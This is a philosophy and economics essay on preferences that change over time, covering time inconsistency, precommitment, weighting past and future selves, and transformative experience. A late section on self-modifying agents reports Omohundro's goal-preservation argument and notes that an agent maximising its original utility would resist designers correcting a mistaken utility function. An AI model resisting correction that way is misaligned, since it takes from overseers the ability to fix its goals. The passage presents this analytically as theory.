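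In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Strotz worked out which way of discounting avoids such reversals. Let λ(*d*) be the weight a person gives to a reward that is *d* days away. To rank dated rewards the same way as time passes, she must keep the same ratio between the weights of any two dates. The ratio λ(*d* + 1)/λ(*d*) must then be the same constant *k* for every *d*, so λ(*d*) = *k*ᵈ if a reward today has a weight of 1. For Clara, the ratio is 1/2 between today and tomorrow but 1 between any two consecutive later days.

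If she instead took off 10 per cent for each day of delay, the two rewards would be worth about 3.5 and 4.7 to her on day 0, and 10 and 13.5 on day 10. The later reward would be worth 1.35 times as much as the earlier one on both days, so she would carry out her plan to wait.

Like the impatient person who had to choose between Friday and Saturday, Clara reverses her ranking of dated rewards while her attitude to delay stays the same. Whether her utility has changed therefore depends on whether we describe the rewards by date or by delay. Strotz combined the two descriptions when he wrote that a man who drops yesterday's plan has a new discount function, which is the old one moved forward in time.

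Describing Clara's preferences by delay makes her choices easy to predict, because one short rule covers every day. But "10 today" refers to a different event each day. Two children who each want the last slice of cake "for me" have the same preference in those words, yet they disagree about who should get the slice. Clara on day 0 and Clara on day 10 disagree in the same way about which reward she should take. A complete outcome contains dates but not delays, since a history in which she receives 10 on day 10 is the same history whenever she considers it. By the comparison test, her utility has changed.

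This kind of change is much more regular than Ruth's, but we could check whether impatience caused hers too. Perhaps she has always thought that the arguments of the city are worth the effort, but at 40 she wants some quiet right away. If so, at 40 she should still want to live in the city from 60 on, and at 60 she may well put it off again. If at 40 she wants to spend her sixties in the country too, impatience does not explain why she moved.

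### Halevy's test of time consistency

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes three properties that a person's preferences among dated payments may have:

- Stationarity concerns her preferences on a single day. If we move both payments later by the same amount of time, her ranking of them stays the same.
- Time invariance compares her preferences on different days while the delays stay the same. If she prefers $100 today to $105 in a week, she has the same preference next month about $100 on that day and $105 a week later.
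- Time consistency compares her preferences on different days while the dates stay the same. If she now prefers $105 in week 5 to $100 in week 4, she still does when week 4 arrives.

If a person is time-invariant, her utility over payments described by how long she must wait for them stays the same over time, and if she is time-consistent, her utility over payments described by date stays the same. Clara is time-invariant but neither stationary nor time-consistent.

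Halevy proves that any two of the properties imply the third. Suppose someone's preferences are time-invariant and time-consistent, and she prefers $100 today to $105 next week. Because her preferences are time-invariant, when week 4 arrives she will prefer $100 then to $105 in week 5. Because they are time-consistent, she already has that preference today. So today she prefers the earlier payment in both pairs, as stationarity requires.

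People can be time-consistent without being stationary. Strotz values champagne more on 26 September, his birthday. He may prefer champagne on the 26th to champagne on the 27th without preferring the 27th to the 28th, and he can hold these preferences all year. Schwarz gives a similar example about wine on a particular day and concludes that stationarity, unlike time consistency, has no intuitive appeal. Strotz's preferences also violate time invariance, because "champagne today" is worth more to him on his birthday.

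Most earlier experiments asked people about near and distant payments on a single day, so they tested only stationarity. Halevy also asked the same people again later. His subjects were first-year students at the University of British Columbia, whose weekly tutorials made it easy to pay them on time. In week 0, each student filled in a list of twelve choices between $100 at once and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later. The amount at which a student switched to waiting showed how much she had to be offered to wait a week. Another list offered the $100 in week 4 and the other amount in week 5. In week 4, the students chose again between $100 at once and the other amounts a week later, without seeing their earlier answers.

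Students knew from the start that a coin toss would decide whether their week 0 or week 4 choices about those two weeks counted. They also filled in lists with $10 in place of $100. Halevy paid a few randomly chosen students according to the $100 lists and the rest according to the $10 lists.

The 117 students in the main analysis gave these answers on the $100 lists:

| Pattern of answers | Students | Share |
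|---|---|---|
| Stationary, time-invariant and time-consistent | 41 | 35% |
| Time-consistent only | 15 | 13% |
| Stationary only | 25 | 21% |
| Time-invariant only | 12 | 10% |
| None of the three | 24 | 21% |

Of the students, 56, or 48 per cent, were time-consistent. The share rises to 60 per cent if we ignore differences of $1, which can arise when a student is indifferent between the two payments on a line. Halevy also ran the experiment with 59 students who did not know they would choose again, and paid them only for their later choices. In that group, 42 per cent were time-consistent, or 56 per cent if we ignore differences of $1.

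Clara's pattern was rare. Of the 12 students who were only time-invariant, just 3 were more impatient about immediate payments than about distant ones. The 25 students who were only stationary had been equally patient about near and distant delays in week 0, so a test on a single day would not have shown that their answers would change.

A student who changed her answers may have been revising her plan after news, such as an unexpected bill in week 4, rather than abandoning it because her ranking had reversed. Halevy found some support for this explanation. Twenty-five students chose the immediate payment on every line of at least one list, as someone short of cash might, and 18 of them had become more impatient by week 4. Of the other 92 students, 55 per cent were time-consistent. But even in this group, 15 of the 53 students with stationary preferences changed their answers.

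Money may also be a poor substitute for enjoyment. Someone who receives $100 today doesn't have to spend it today, so her choices may reveal more about her bank balance than about how she weighs pleasures at different dates. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger found that, on average, people were inconsistent when deciding when to do unpleasant work but consistent in decisions about money. Halevy thinks that differences in how they ran the two tasks may explain this. In his own results, many people kept the same ranking of dated payments over a month and many did not. Those results cannot show how often a change of ranking was a change in utility over complete outcomes.

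### Ulysses and the potential addict

Strotz began his paper with lines from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens sing, but he knows their song will make him want to steer towards them, to his ruin. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs them to free him.

Ulysses foresees that his preferences will reverse and prevents himself from acting on the later ones. Strotz calls this precommitment and contrasts it with two other ways of behaving. A naive person adopts whatever plan looks best now, without realising that he will not carry it out. Someone who practises "consistent planning", whom economists now call sophisticated, rejects any plan he would later abandon and chooses the best of the rest.

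Lotito discusses an example from the economist Peter Hammond that shows how these approaches differ. A man is thinking of trying an addictive drug. He would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop, and he would rather never take it than become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer addiction to stopping. The philosopher Edward McClennen later added resolute choice, in which a person makes the plan he thinks best and carries it out even though he prefers something else when the time comes.

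| Approach | Hammond's potential addict | Ulysses |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Starts, means to stop, and becomes an addict | Listens unbound and steers towards the Sirens |
| Precommitment | Starts, after arranging for someone to make him stop | Listens while tied to the mast |
| Consistent planning | Never starts | Takes a route from which he cannot hear the song |
| Resolute choice | Starts, and stops as planned | Listens unbound and sails on |

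Precommitment can be worth a lot to an agent. If Clara leaves herself free, she will take the 10, which is worth 5 to her on day 0. To bind herself to wait, she would accept anything above 10 on day 11 instead of the 15, giving up almost a third of the reward. Strotz thought people often make such sacrifices, for example by putting money into Christmas savings clubs that pay little interest. He had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He also expected people to regret their commitments when the time came, because they wouldn't have needed a commitment they never wanted to escape.

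According to Strotz, people don't bind themselves more often because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities. If Clara cannot touch her money until day 11, she cannot yield to impatience on day 10, but she also cannot pay for an emergency. She would like an arrangement that lets her revise her plan after unexpected news but not abandon it on a whim. This is hard to arrange because on day 10 she has a strong incentive to describe a whim as an emergency.

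Consistent planning doesn't require binding oneself in advance, but it gives up the best outcome. Hammond's man never takes the drug, although at the start he would rather take it and then stop. Anyone who watches only his behavior would also miss the reversal in his preferences, because he seems simply to dislike drugs. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which naive and sophisticated consumers with changing tastes choose the same plan, and an unchanging utility function can represent that plan.

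Strotz supposed that most people are born overvaluing the near future and learn thrift from their parents. Some come to discount at a constant rate, so their tastes have changed. Others only learn to behave as if they did, and they occasionally lapse into splurges and binges. Because the two groups behave alike most of the time, steady behaviour is weak evidence that a person's utility is steady.

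Through resolute choice, Hammond's man gets the outcome he ranks highest at the start without binding himself in advance. Critics doubt that he can choose this way. If people always choose what they prefer at the time, a man who will prefer addiction once he has started cannot carry out a plan to stop, and he would be foolish to rely on it. For a behaviourist, choices define preferences, so a man who stops thereby prefers stopping, which means his ranking never reversed and he needed no resolve. Resolute choice makes sense only if preferences are states of mind that a person can fail to act on.

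McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier think it is also rational. In their view, a rational person follows the way of deliberating that serves her concerns best overall, even when a particular step does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this view against a puzzle by Gregory Kavka. A billionaire will pay someone $1 million tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day. By the afternoon she will either have the money or not, so drinking can gain her nothing. But if she knows at midnight that she won't drink, she can hardly intend to. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that she should form the plan and then drink. Many people find this absurd and count it against the theory.

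### Paying twice to end up where one began

Suppose Clara owns a claim to 10 on day 10. On day 0, a dealer offers to exchange it for a claim to 15 on day 11, for an immediate fee of 1. She values the new claim at 7.5, or 6.5 after the fee, and the old one at 5, so she accepts. On day 10, the dealer offers to reverse the exchange for another fee of 1. She now values the 10 at 10, or 9 after the fee, and the 15 at 7.5, so she accepts again. She now has her original claim back and has paid the dealer 2 units in fees.

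Clara does badly by the standards she holds on each day. On day 0, she would value making both trades at −1 + (10 − 1)/2 = 3.5 and refusing both at 5. On day 10, even if she ignores the first fee because it is past, she has 9 when she could have had 10.

This resembles the money pump, an argument that people with circular preferences are irrational. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A. He pays a dollar for each of three trades and ends up with his original computer and three dollars less. Clara's trouble arises because her preferences change between days, though they are orderly on any one day, whereas Alex's are circular all along.

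She can also avoid the loss by looking ahead. If she knows on day 0 that the dealer will return and that she will trade back, she knows that accepting the first offer leads to 3.5, and she can refuse it. The dealer exploited her failure to predict her own choices. Foresight does not protect her completely, though. If the dealer returns with probability *p*, accepting the first offer has an expected value of 6.5 − 3*p* on day 0, which is more than 5 whenever *p* is below 1/2. So if she thinks he probably won't return, she is right to pay him, and if he does return, she pays twice through bad luck.

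Whether Clara's double payment shows that she is irrational depends partly on how closely we identify her with her later self. Suppose a couple share a theatre subscription. One pays the box office a fee to change Tuesday's opera to a comedy, and the next day the other pays to change it back. Both would rather have kept the money. Yet neither has irrational preferences, and each may have acted sensibly, given that they disagree and do not trust each other. Strotz similarly described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared them to brothers who take turns controlling a family estate.

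The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that inconsistency may be unavoidable for someone who changes so much over time that she has no lasting concerns. On its account, the puzzling cases are people who do have such concerns but serve them badly. If Clara is saving for a deposit on a flat throughout, she always has a reason not to hand money to dealers, and we can fairly criticise her if she does. Ruth may have fewer concerns that last from 20 to 40. If she pays at 20 to commit herself to the city and pays at 40 to get out, she has wasted money she would have liked to keep at both ages. But the waste does not show that either of her rankings is mistaken, and how much weight to give each is a separate problem.

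### Intentions that resist reconsideration

If Clara simply waited once she had decided to, she would need neither ropes nor careful prediction. The philosopher Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, explains why people might be right to stick to their decisions. They have limited time and attention, and they need to coordinate with each other and with their own later actions. Someone who intends to fly to Rome on Friday can book a hotel and arrange to meet a friend there, but only if she does not reopen the question every morning. So Bratman sees an intention as a commitment that resists reconsideration, not just a strong desire. Usually she leaves her plans alone out of habit, without deliberating about whether to reconsider them, unless something important comes up. Such habits can be reasonable because they serve her well in general.

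Plans are also useful when preferences give no guidance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example of Broome's in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better, and they are not equally good either. Abraham may then reasonably set out for the mountain and, at its foot, reasonably turn back. But turning back is worse than never having set out, because he has damaged his son's trust in him. His ranking has not reversed, and he has learned nothing. If he had treated his first decision as settled, he could not have reached this result by a series of reasonable steps.

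For cases of temptation, Bratman adds that a planner should consider how she will see her choices at the end of the plan. Someone who keeps putting off her pension contributions will reach retirement and wish she had saved, and this expected regret gives her a reason not to adjust the plan each month. He does not treat this as an absolute rule, since regret can be misguided.

The condition separates passing temptations from lasting changes. If Ruth moves to the country at 40 and expects to be glad of it for the rest of her life, she has no future regret to avoid, so the condition does not require her to keep the plan she made at 20. But a contented addict who will never wish he had stopped is in the same position, and most people would be less willing to excuse him. Treating the two cases differently requires a judgement about which later attitudes deserve respect, and the absence of regret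 cannot provide it.

A more basic objection is that an agent needs a present reason to keep a plan she no longer prefers. On day 10, Clara knows that she decided to wait, but she also knows that she now values the 10 more than the 15. *Guard against temptation* raises this difficulty for accounts on which it is rational not to reconsider an intention. It asks how a person can be motivated to follow a plan against her current judgement, and how she can rationally form the plan if she expects her judgement to shift.

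Bratman's appeal to habit answers the objection only while the agent follows the habit. If Clara does not reconsider on day 10, she does not judge that taking the 10 would be better, so she has no such judgement to overcome. But once she has compared the rewards, the general benefits of not comparing them do not give her a reason to wait. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart called a similar mistake "rule-worship", which means obeying a useful rule even when breaking it would do more good. Bratman grants that this is a strong objection and defends his view only for cases where people do not deliberate about whether to reconsider.

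Some philosophers think that people can resist temptation without any special loyalty to plans. In an example from Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, someone takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing will never prevent her from finishing, but if she browses for long enough she will run out of time. She has to stop while she can still finish, even though one more second of browsing would be slightly better at that moment. Her reason for stopping is that she still wants to finish the memo, and she need not have decided in advance when to stop. This reason depends on her having the goal throughout, so it is less help to Clara, who on day 10 has no further goal that waiting would serve.

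Clara could have such a goal if she cared about being someone who keeps her resolutions. Suppose this adds 3 to the value of waiting. On day 10, waiting is then worth 7.5 + 3 = 10.5 to her, while taking the 10 is still worth 10, so she has a present reason to wait. But now she prefers to wait, so she is no longer keeping a plan against her preference. Bratman has moved towards this kind of answer in his later work. He suggests that when rationality requires someone to stick to a plan, she may also be under rational pressure to change her current preferences to fit it.

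## Choosing when one's own utility may change

Suppose that at 20 Ruth can sign a binding agreement about where she will live from 40 on. Her utilities are those of story (c), so she now prefers the city, and she knows that at 40 she will prefer the country. Expected utility theory combines one utility function with one set of probabilities, so it doesn't settle whether she should use her present utility function or her later one.

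### Whether only present utility counts

The philosopher Yoaav Isaacs thinks the answer is easy. In his view, an agent should maximise expected utility using the utilities and probabilities she has now, so Ruth should sign for the city. One argument for this is that rationality consists in taking effective means to one's ends, and Ruth does not yet have the ends she will have at 40.

This answer can allow for many changes of taste, as with the child who expects to like olives. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park at ninety if he pays £50 now. Erik loves theme parks but expects to dislike them by then. If he loves them only for the thrill, turning the offer down is already the better choice by his present utility.

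It also gives a plausible result when someone thinks her later values will be wrong. The blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* describes a person who holds liberal views on immigration, expects to lose them over the next 20 years, and can choose now which policy her country will have at the end of that time. The post concludes that she should choose the liberal policy, because she rejects the values she expects to acquire.

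But people don't always reject their later values. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives the example of someone deciding whether to adopt a child. He now prefers his current life, in which he has close friends and helps at an evening club for disabled adults. If he adopted, he would come to prefer being a parent. He doesn't think parents with that preference are mistaken, and he might have it himself for forty years. It seems odd to give those years no weight just because they haven't started.

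Choosing by later utility alone is no better. Pettigrew's Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will have a very high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and prefer having had that child to having had any other. She would later be glad she hadn't waited, but that is hardly a good reason to conceive now. Another of his characters, Cheragh, is deciding whether to write a novel, and whichever option she takes, she will later assign the other higher utility. Writing the novel would raise her literary standards so far that she would wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

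The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit suggested asking which preferences one would prefer to have. At 20, Ruth would rather go on loving the city. But at 40 she will probably be glad that she loves quiet, so her preferences about her preferences will have changed too. As Pettigrew points out, she would still need to know whether to follow the ones she has at 20 or the ones she will have at 40.

### Weighing utilities from different times

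Pettigrew's own answer is that a person should choose as if on behalf of a group, whose members are her past, present and future selves. Each self has a utility function, and the person who has to choose uses a weighted average of them:

*U*(*o*) = Σ *w*ₜ *u*ₜ(*o*),

where *o* is an outcome, *u*ₜ is her utility function at time *t*, and the weights *w*ₜ add up to 1. She combines this average with her present probabilities in the usual way.

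If Ruth gives equal weight to her utilities at 20 and at 40, the city and the country tie. But as we saw with the table of her city and country tastes, we could equally well double her utilities at 40, and then the country wins:

| | City | Country |
|---|---|---|
| Utility at 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Utility at 40 | 3 | 9 |
| Average with equal weights | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Utility at 40, doubled | 6 | 18 |
| Average after doubling | 8 | 11 |

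We can't avoid this by changing the weights, because a weight has no definite effect until the scales are fixed. On the first scale, the city ranks higher if the weight on Ruth's utility at 20 is more than 1/2. After the doubling, that weight has to be more than 2/3. To say that she counts her preferences at both ages equally, we need to know whether the 6 units between city and country at 20 represent as strong a preference as the 6 units between them at 40. We can't learn this from her choices among gambles at each age, since they are the same whichever scale we use.

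If utility is only a summary of choices, there is no fact about which scale is right. Pettigrew instead thinks that the strength of a desire is a real feature of a person's mind, and that gambles help us measure it. He quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who wrote that a person must value a university education very highly if he risks his life to escape from a despotic government and get one. But the risks a person takes show only how much he values an education compared with other things he wants at the time.

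Pettigrew also argues for averages because he thinks a compromise should not be further from anyone's attitudes than it has to be. Suppose Ruth settled on 5 for both the city and the country. If each pair of utilities is a point on a graph, this compromise is about 5.1 units from her utilities at 20 and 4.5 from her utilities at 40. The equal average of 6.5 for both is closer to both, about 4.3 units from each. Pettigrew proves that a compromise can be improved on in this way if and only if it is not a weighted average. The argument assumes that Ruth should compromise, which a defender of present utility denies, and that the two functions are already on one scale.

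### Finding a common scale

Pettigrew considers several ways to put the utilities on one scale. One is to set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 for every self. If city and country were the only options, Ruth's preference would then be equally strong at both ages. But suppose that by 40 she has imagined a third possibility, such as life in a prison camp, which would be −9 on her scale at that age. If we rescale, the prison camp becomes 0, the city 2/3 and the country 1. The gap between city and country has shrunk to a third of what it was, so her utility at 40 counts for less in the choice between them. This happens only because she has thought of something terrible, not because she has come to care less about living in the country.

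Another way is to look for two outcomes whose utility has stayed the same. Pettigrew's Aneri, who is considering joining the police, expects the job to make her value conformity more. She might say that she will like chocolate and vanilla ice cream as much as before. But a fully described outcome that includes chocolate ice cream also specifies her career, and she will evaluate every such outcome differently once she values conformity more. At most, she can say that having chocolate instead of vanilla will still add the same amount to a life.

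That would fix the size of the unit but not the zero point. The unit is enough for Ruth's agreement, because adding 5 to both of her utilities at 40 raises the averages for city and country by the same amount. It is not enough if her choice affects which later self will exist. Suppose she will have country tastes at 40 only if she spends her summers in a village. Adding 5 to the utilities of the self with country tastes, but not to those of the self without them, would then favour spending summers there for no good reason.

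Harsanyi proposed asking someone to rank combinations of an outcome and a person, such as being Ben with a certain job and being Camille with another. Ruth could compare her four combinations of home and tastes this way, provided she could imagine each accurately. But Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, shows that a person may rank such combinations differently at different times. He considers a struggling artist who could become a successful banker with a banker's preferences. The artist might rate that life at 0.3 on a scale where his worst combination is 0 and his best is 1. After the change, he might rate the same life at 1 on a scale set by his new worst and best combinations. Voorhoeve thinks we neglect something important whichever rating we use to measure the man's welfare. If we use the later one, we ignore his present interest in what sort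 of person he becomes, and if we use the earlier one, we judge the banker by values alien to him. Voorhoeve suggests measuring welfare by a list of goods that people with many different values would recognise.

Pettigrew settles on comparing differences in utility. Suppose that at 20 Ruth also assigned 8 to a small town, 6 to a houseboat and 1 to a suburb. At 40 she judges that the city has fallen in her estimation by as much as she used to prefer a small town to a suburb (8 − 1 = 7), and that the country has risen by as much as she used to prefer a houseboat to a suburb (6 − 1 = 5). Her utilities at 40 must then be 10 − 7 = 3 for the city and 4 + 5 = 9 for the country, not the doubled figures of 6 and 18.

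Pettigrew thinks it is reasonable to expect people to make such judgements. But Ruth has to sign at 20, when she can only guess how strongly she will feel at 40. At 40, she will have to rely on her memory of how she felt at 20. If her guess and her later judgement differ, they may lead to different choices, and the method doesn't determine which to trust.

### What sets the weights

Suppose Ruth has found a common scale. Pettigrew thinks rationality puts few limits on the weights, but some weights are more reasonable than others. He draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit's idea that shared memories, beliefs and values may connect a person more closely to some of her future selves than to others. Ruth can then reasonably give more weight to selves who resemble her present self.

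In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance. She discusses his example of Fernando, who can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to, but knows that after retiring he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should bind himself, since he is more closely connected to his present self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who now wants the portraits but will later prefer to give to charity. By the same reasoning, she should bind herself to buying portraits, though it seems at least as reasonable to follow her later, morally better values. Pettigrew could add that morally better values deserve more weight. But Burri's objection is that if the theory can accommodate any such consideration, the considerations guide the choice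 rather than the theory. She doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

Weighting by resemblance also doesn't stop Ruth's preference from reversing between 20 and 40. Suppose at each age she gives a weight of 0.7 to the utility she has then and 0.3 to the other. At 20, the city scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9 and the country 5.5. At 40, the city scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1 and the country 7.5. She would sign for the city at 20 and want to cancel the agreement at 40, as she would if she used only her present utility. The reversal disappears only if she uses the same weights at both ages, which means that at one age or both, her present utility can't get the greater weight.

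The blog post offers another way to decide whose utility counts, based on the kind of value at stake. An aesthetic experience or a day at a water park matters only while one is having it, so only the utility one has at that time should count. People value friendships and careers even when they are not engaged in them, so a person's views of them at all times count, and the view she holds longest counts most. On questions of right and wrong, the person choosing should rely on her present judgement alone.

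If Ruth's change of mind is about what she enjoys, she should choose the country under this proposal. If she regards the two lives as careers or friendships, the answer depends on how long she holds each view. With 20 more years of her present utilities and 40 of the later ones, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, and the country is better, with an average of about 7.3 against 5.3 for the city. If she thinks that a quiet life is a moral failure, she should sign for the city. But Ruth may also change her mind about which sort of value is at stake, and see the choice as a question of right and wrong at 20 but as a matter of taste at 40.

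### Whether past desires have a claim

If later utilities count because they belong to the same person, it is hard to see why earlier ones shouldn't. *Prudence* (Bricker 1980) describes a prudent life as one in which a person best coordinates and satisfies her past, present and future desires. Parfit tested this idea in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by asking whether he would have any reason to write poems now if he had always wanted to be a poet but no longer did. In his example, he had wanted when young to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting to be one.

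Most people would say that he doesn't. But Parfit's question is awkward for anyone who tells the young to save for old age because all parts of a life matter equally. That person gives weight to desires people don't have yet, and so has to explain why desires they no longer have should count for nothing. A defender of present utility doesn't have to explain this, since on that view neither sort of desire counts in itself.

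Rønnow-Rasmussen, in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, rejects the possible explanation that it is too late to satisfy a past desire. If someone wanted ten years ago for something to happen today, and it does, her desire is satisfied. Otherwise there would be little point in carrying out the wishes of the dying. Someone could reply that satisfying a desire matters only if the person gets pleasure from it. But then many present desires would not count either, such as a father's desire that his daughters be happy whether or not he ever finds out that they are.

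Rønnow-Rasmussen's example against always counting past desires concerns a moral theory on which we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible, but it applies here too. Tom is indifferent about selling the house where he and his sister grew up. She once strongly opposed selling it and now mildly favours it. If strength is all that matters, her old preference outweighs her new one, and Tom should keep the house although neither of them now wants to. A similar problem can arise when someone chooses for herself. If Ruth at 40 gives her utility at 20 equal weight, city and country tie at 6.5, and she has no reason to choose the life she now much prefers.

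Pettigrew thinks that someone who justly benefits today from sacrifices her past self made should give some weight to what that self wanted. Suppose Ruth spent her twenties saving for a flat in the city. On this view, she has some reason at 40 not to spend all the money on a cottage. If she had saved nothing, her old love of the city would give her no such reason. This looks more like an obligation of gratitude than a requirement of consistency, so it will persuade only those who think a person can owe something to herself.

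### Experiences one cannot foresee

So far, Ruth has known what her utilities at 40 will be. L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people cannot know their future utilities before making some of the most important choices. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone what it is like and nothing else could have taught her that, as when she tastes durian for the first time. An experience is personally transformative if it changes her core preferences. Paul thinks having a first child is usually both.

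Suppose someone tries to decide whether to have a child by imagining what it would be like for her. According to Paul, she can't do this, because she can only learn what being a parent is like by becoming one. So she can't tell how valuable that life would be for her, or work out the expected utility of having a child. She also can't rely on her present preferences, since having the child may replace them. Paul concludes that she cannot rationally make the choice in this way.

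Paul challenges the idea that people can use their utilities to work out what to prefer and to justify their choices. As the blog post notes, Paul's challenge doesn't threaten decision theory as a set of consistency conditions on preferences. A prospective parent's preferences can be consistent however little she knows.

Paul's solution is to choose on the basis of what she calls revelatory value. On her view, a person should ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become, rather than try to predict whether it will be pleasant. She can know in advance whether she wants this. But the value of discovery doesn't seem enough to settle the matter. Losing one's sight would also reveal a new way of living, and most people wouldn't choose it. They seem to have a good idea of how bad it would be, even though they don't know what it would be like.

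People may be able to judge the value of an experience without being able to imagine it. Some of Paul's critics, including Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa, argue that we can learn how valuable an experience is from the testimony of people who have had it. Krister Bykvist and Stefánsson add that how an experience feels is only part of what matters. Someone may want children because she wants to bring up good people, and she can judge the value of doing that without knowing how it feels.

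Pettigrew replies that we can include a person's uncertainty about her later utilities in the calculation, much as adaptive utility does with her uncertainty about tastes she already has. Suppose a woman assigns a utility of 5 to a life without children. Based on what parents like her report, she thinks there is a 0.7 chance that parenthood would have a utility of 8 for her and a 0.3 chance that its utility would be 1. Its expected utility is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9, so she should have a child if nothing else matters.

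Paul has two replies. The first is that statistics about other parents may be too coarse to show how this particular woman will respond. That is a reason to spread the probabilities more widely rather than give up on them. There is also some evidence that these choices are less special than Paul supposes. Mathony and Messerli compared studies of how well people predict their own happiness, and found that people were wrong about equally often for ordinary and transformative experiences, though happiness may not be everything Paul has in mind. Her second reply is that even if the statistics were reliable, a woman who relied on them would have no real acquaintance with the life she was choosing, and Paul thinks such a choice would be inauthentic. This reply concerns how people ought to choose, so data can't refute it. But a patient who chooses an operation because of its success rate doesn't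 seem inauthentic, and it is not clear why a prospective parent who relies on statistics should.

Probabilities don't solve every problem Paul raises. The figures of 8, 1 and 5 have to be on one scale, though they come from different people or different possible selves. The calculation also uses the utility function the woman would have as a parent. Even if she knew for certain that parenthood would have a utility of 8 by that function and 2 by her present one, she would still have to decide which figure to use.

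### Whether an agent would replace its own utility function

Having a child changes a person's preferences as a side effect. A well-known thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky is about whether someone would choose to change their utility function for the sake of the change. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he knows he would then kill, and he doesn't want anyone to be killed. He would be quite satisfied as a killer, but he judges the choice by the values he has before taking the pill.

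The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently intelligent agent would protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self still pursues it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this argument succeeds. At each step in their model, the agent acts and observes the result, and its action also determines its utility function at the next step. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later steps at a constant rate.

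Their example is a program that plays chess and finds a way to replace its utility function with one that assigns 1 to everything. Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, so that a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 10. If the program keeps its function, it plays well and gets 0.8 a step by that function. If it replaces the function, it no longer cares which moves it makes and gets only 0.1 a step by the original function. Whether it makes the change depends on how it evaluates the future:

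| How the agent evaluates the future | Keeping its function | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| By whichever function it will have later | 8 | 10 |
| By its present function, ignoring how the change would affect its play | 8 | 8 |
| By its present function, foreseeing how the change would affect its play | 8 | 1 |

An agent of the first kind, which Everitt and colleagues call hedonistic, makes the change. The second kind is indifferent and might make it by accident. Only the third kind has a reason to refuse. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with the best policy by its original function, every action it later takes will be as good by that function as the one its original policy would have chosen. It may still alter itself in harmless ways, for example to compute faster. It would also resist its designers if they had given it the wrong function and wanted to correct the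 mistake.

Omohundro's conclusion depends on the agent foreseeing the effects of the change and judging them by its present utility. Everitt and colleagues say that the good performance of such an agent is nearly tautological, since they define the agent as one that maximises its original utility. Their theorem therefore isn't an argument that present utility is the right standard. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters may prefer the first row of the table. The forum post *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* discusses a pill, imagined by the philosopher Richard Arneson, that would replace his desires with desires for things like mindless work and television. If a person's good consists only in how satisfied she feels over her lifetime, and the new desires would satisfy her more, taking the pill would be best for her. Most people wouldn't want this pill,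 just as Gandhi didn't want his, which suggests that they care about more than being satisfied.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's utility does not depend on which utility function it has. People often do care which utility function they have. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and sees no point in joking, but would like to value seriousness a little less. He can spend time with a friend whose balance he admires, expecting to pick up her attitude. He would be changing his utility because his present utility favours the change. Ruth refuses the summers in a village because her present utility counts against the change they would cause.

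The theorem also does not show that people's values will be stable, because people rarely foresee the effects of their actions as well as the theorem assumes. In the example based on Dietrich's model, a single summer in a village changed Ruth's taste only a little. She might accept that small change in return for good pay. But she would then mind a second summer less, and a third even less. If she foresaw this at the start, she would either demand enough pay for the first summer to make up for all the later ones it would lead to, or refuse it. But if she considered each summer separately, she could end up with values that she would have refused to adopt in one step.

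### When a new taste changes what others do

Another assumption in the theorem is that what the agent observes does not depend on which utility function it has, apart from the effects of its actions. This is false when other people can see what the agent wants and respond to it. A firm that has a market to itself may then gain by changing its utility, even as judged by its original function. A rival is thinking of entering the market:

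| What happens | Incumbent's utility | Rival's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays out | 2 | 0 |
| Rival enters and incumbent accommodates it | 1 | 1 |
| Rival enters and incumbent fights | 0 | −1 |

Once the rival has entered, accommodating it gives the incumbent 1 and fighting gives it 0, so the incumbent accommodates. The rival can work this out, so it expects 1 from entering and 0 from staying out. It therefore enters, and the incumbent gets 1. Threatening to fight makes no difference, because the rival knows that the incumbent would not want to carry out the threat.

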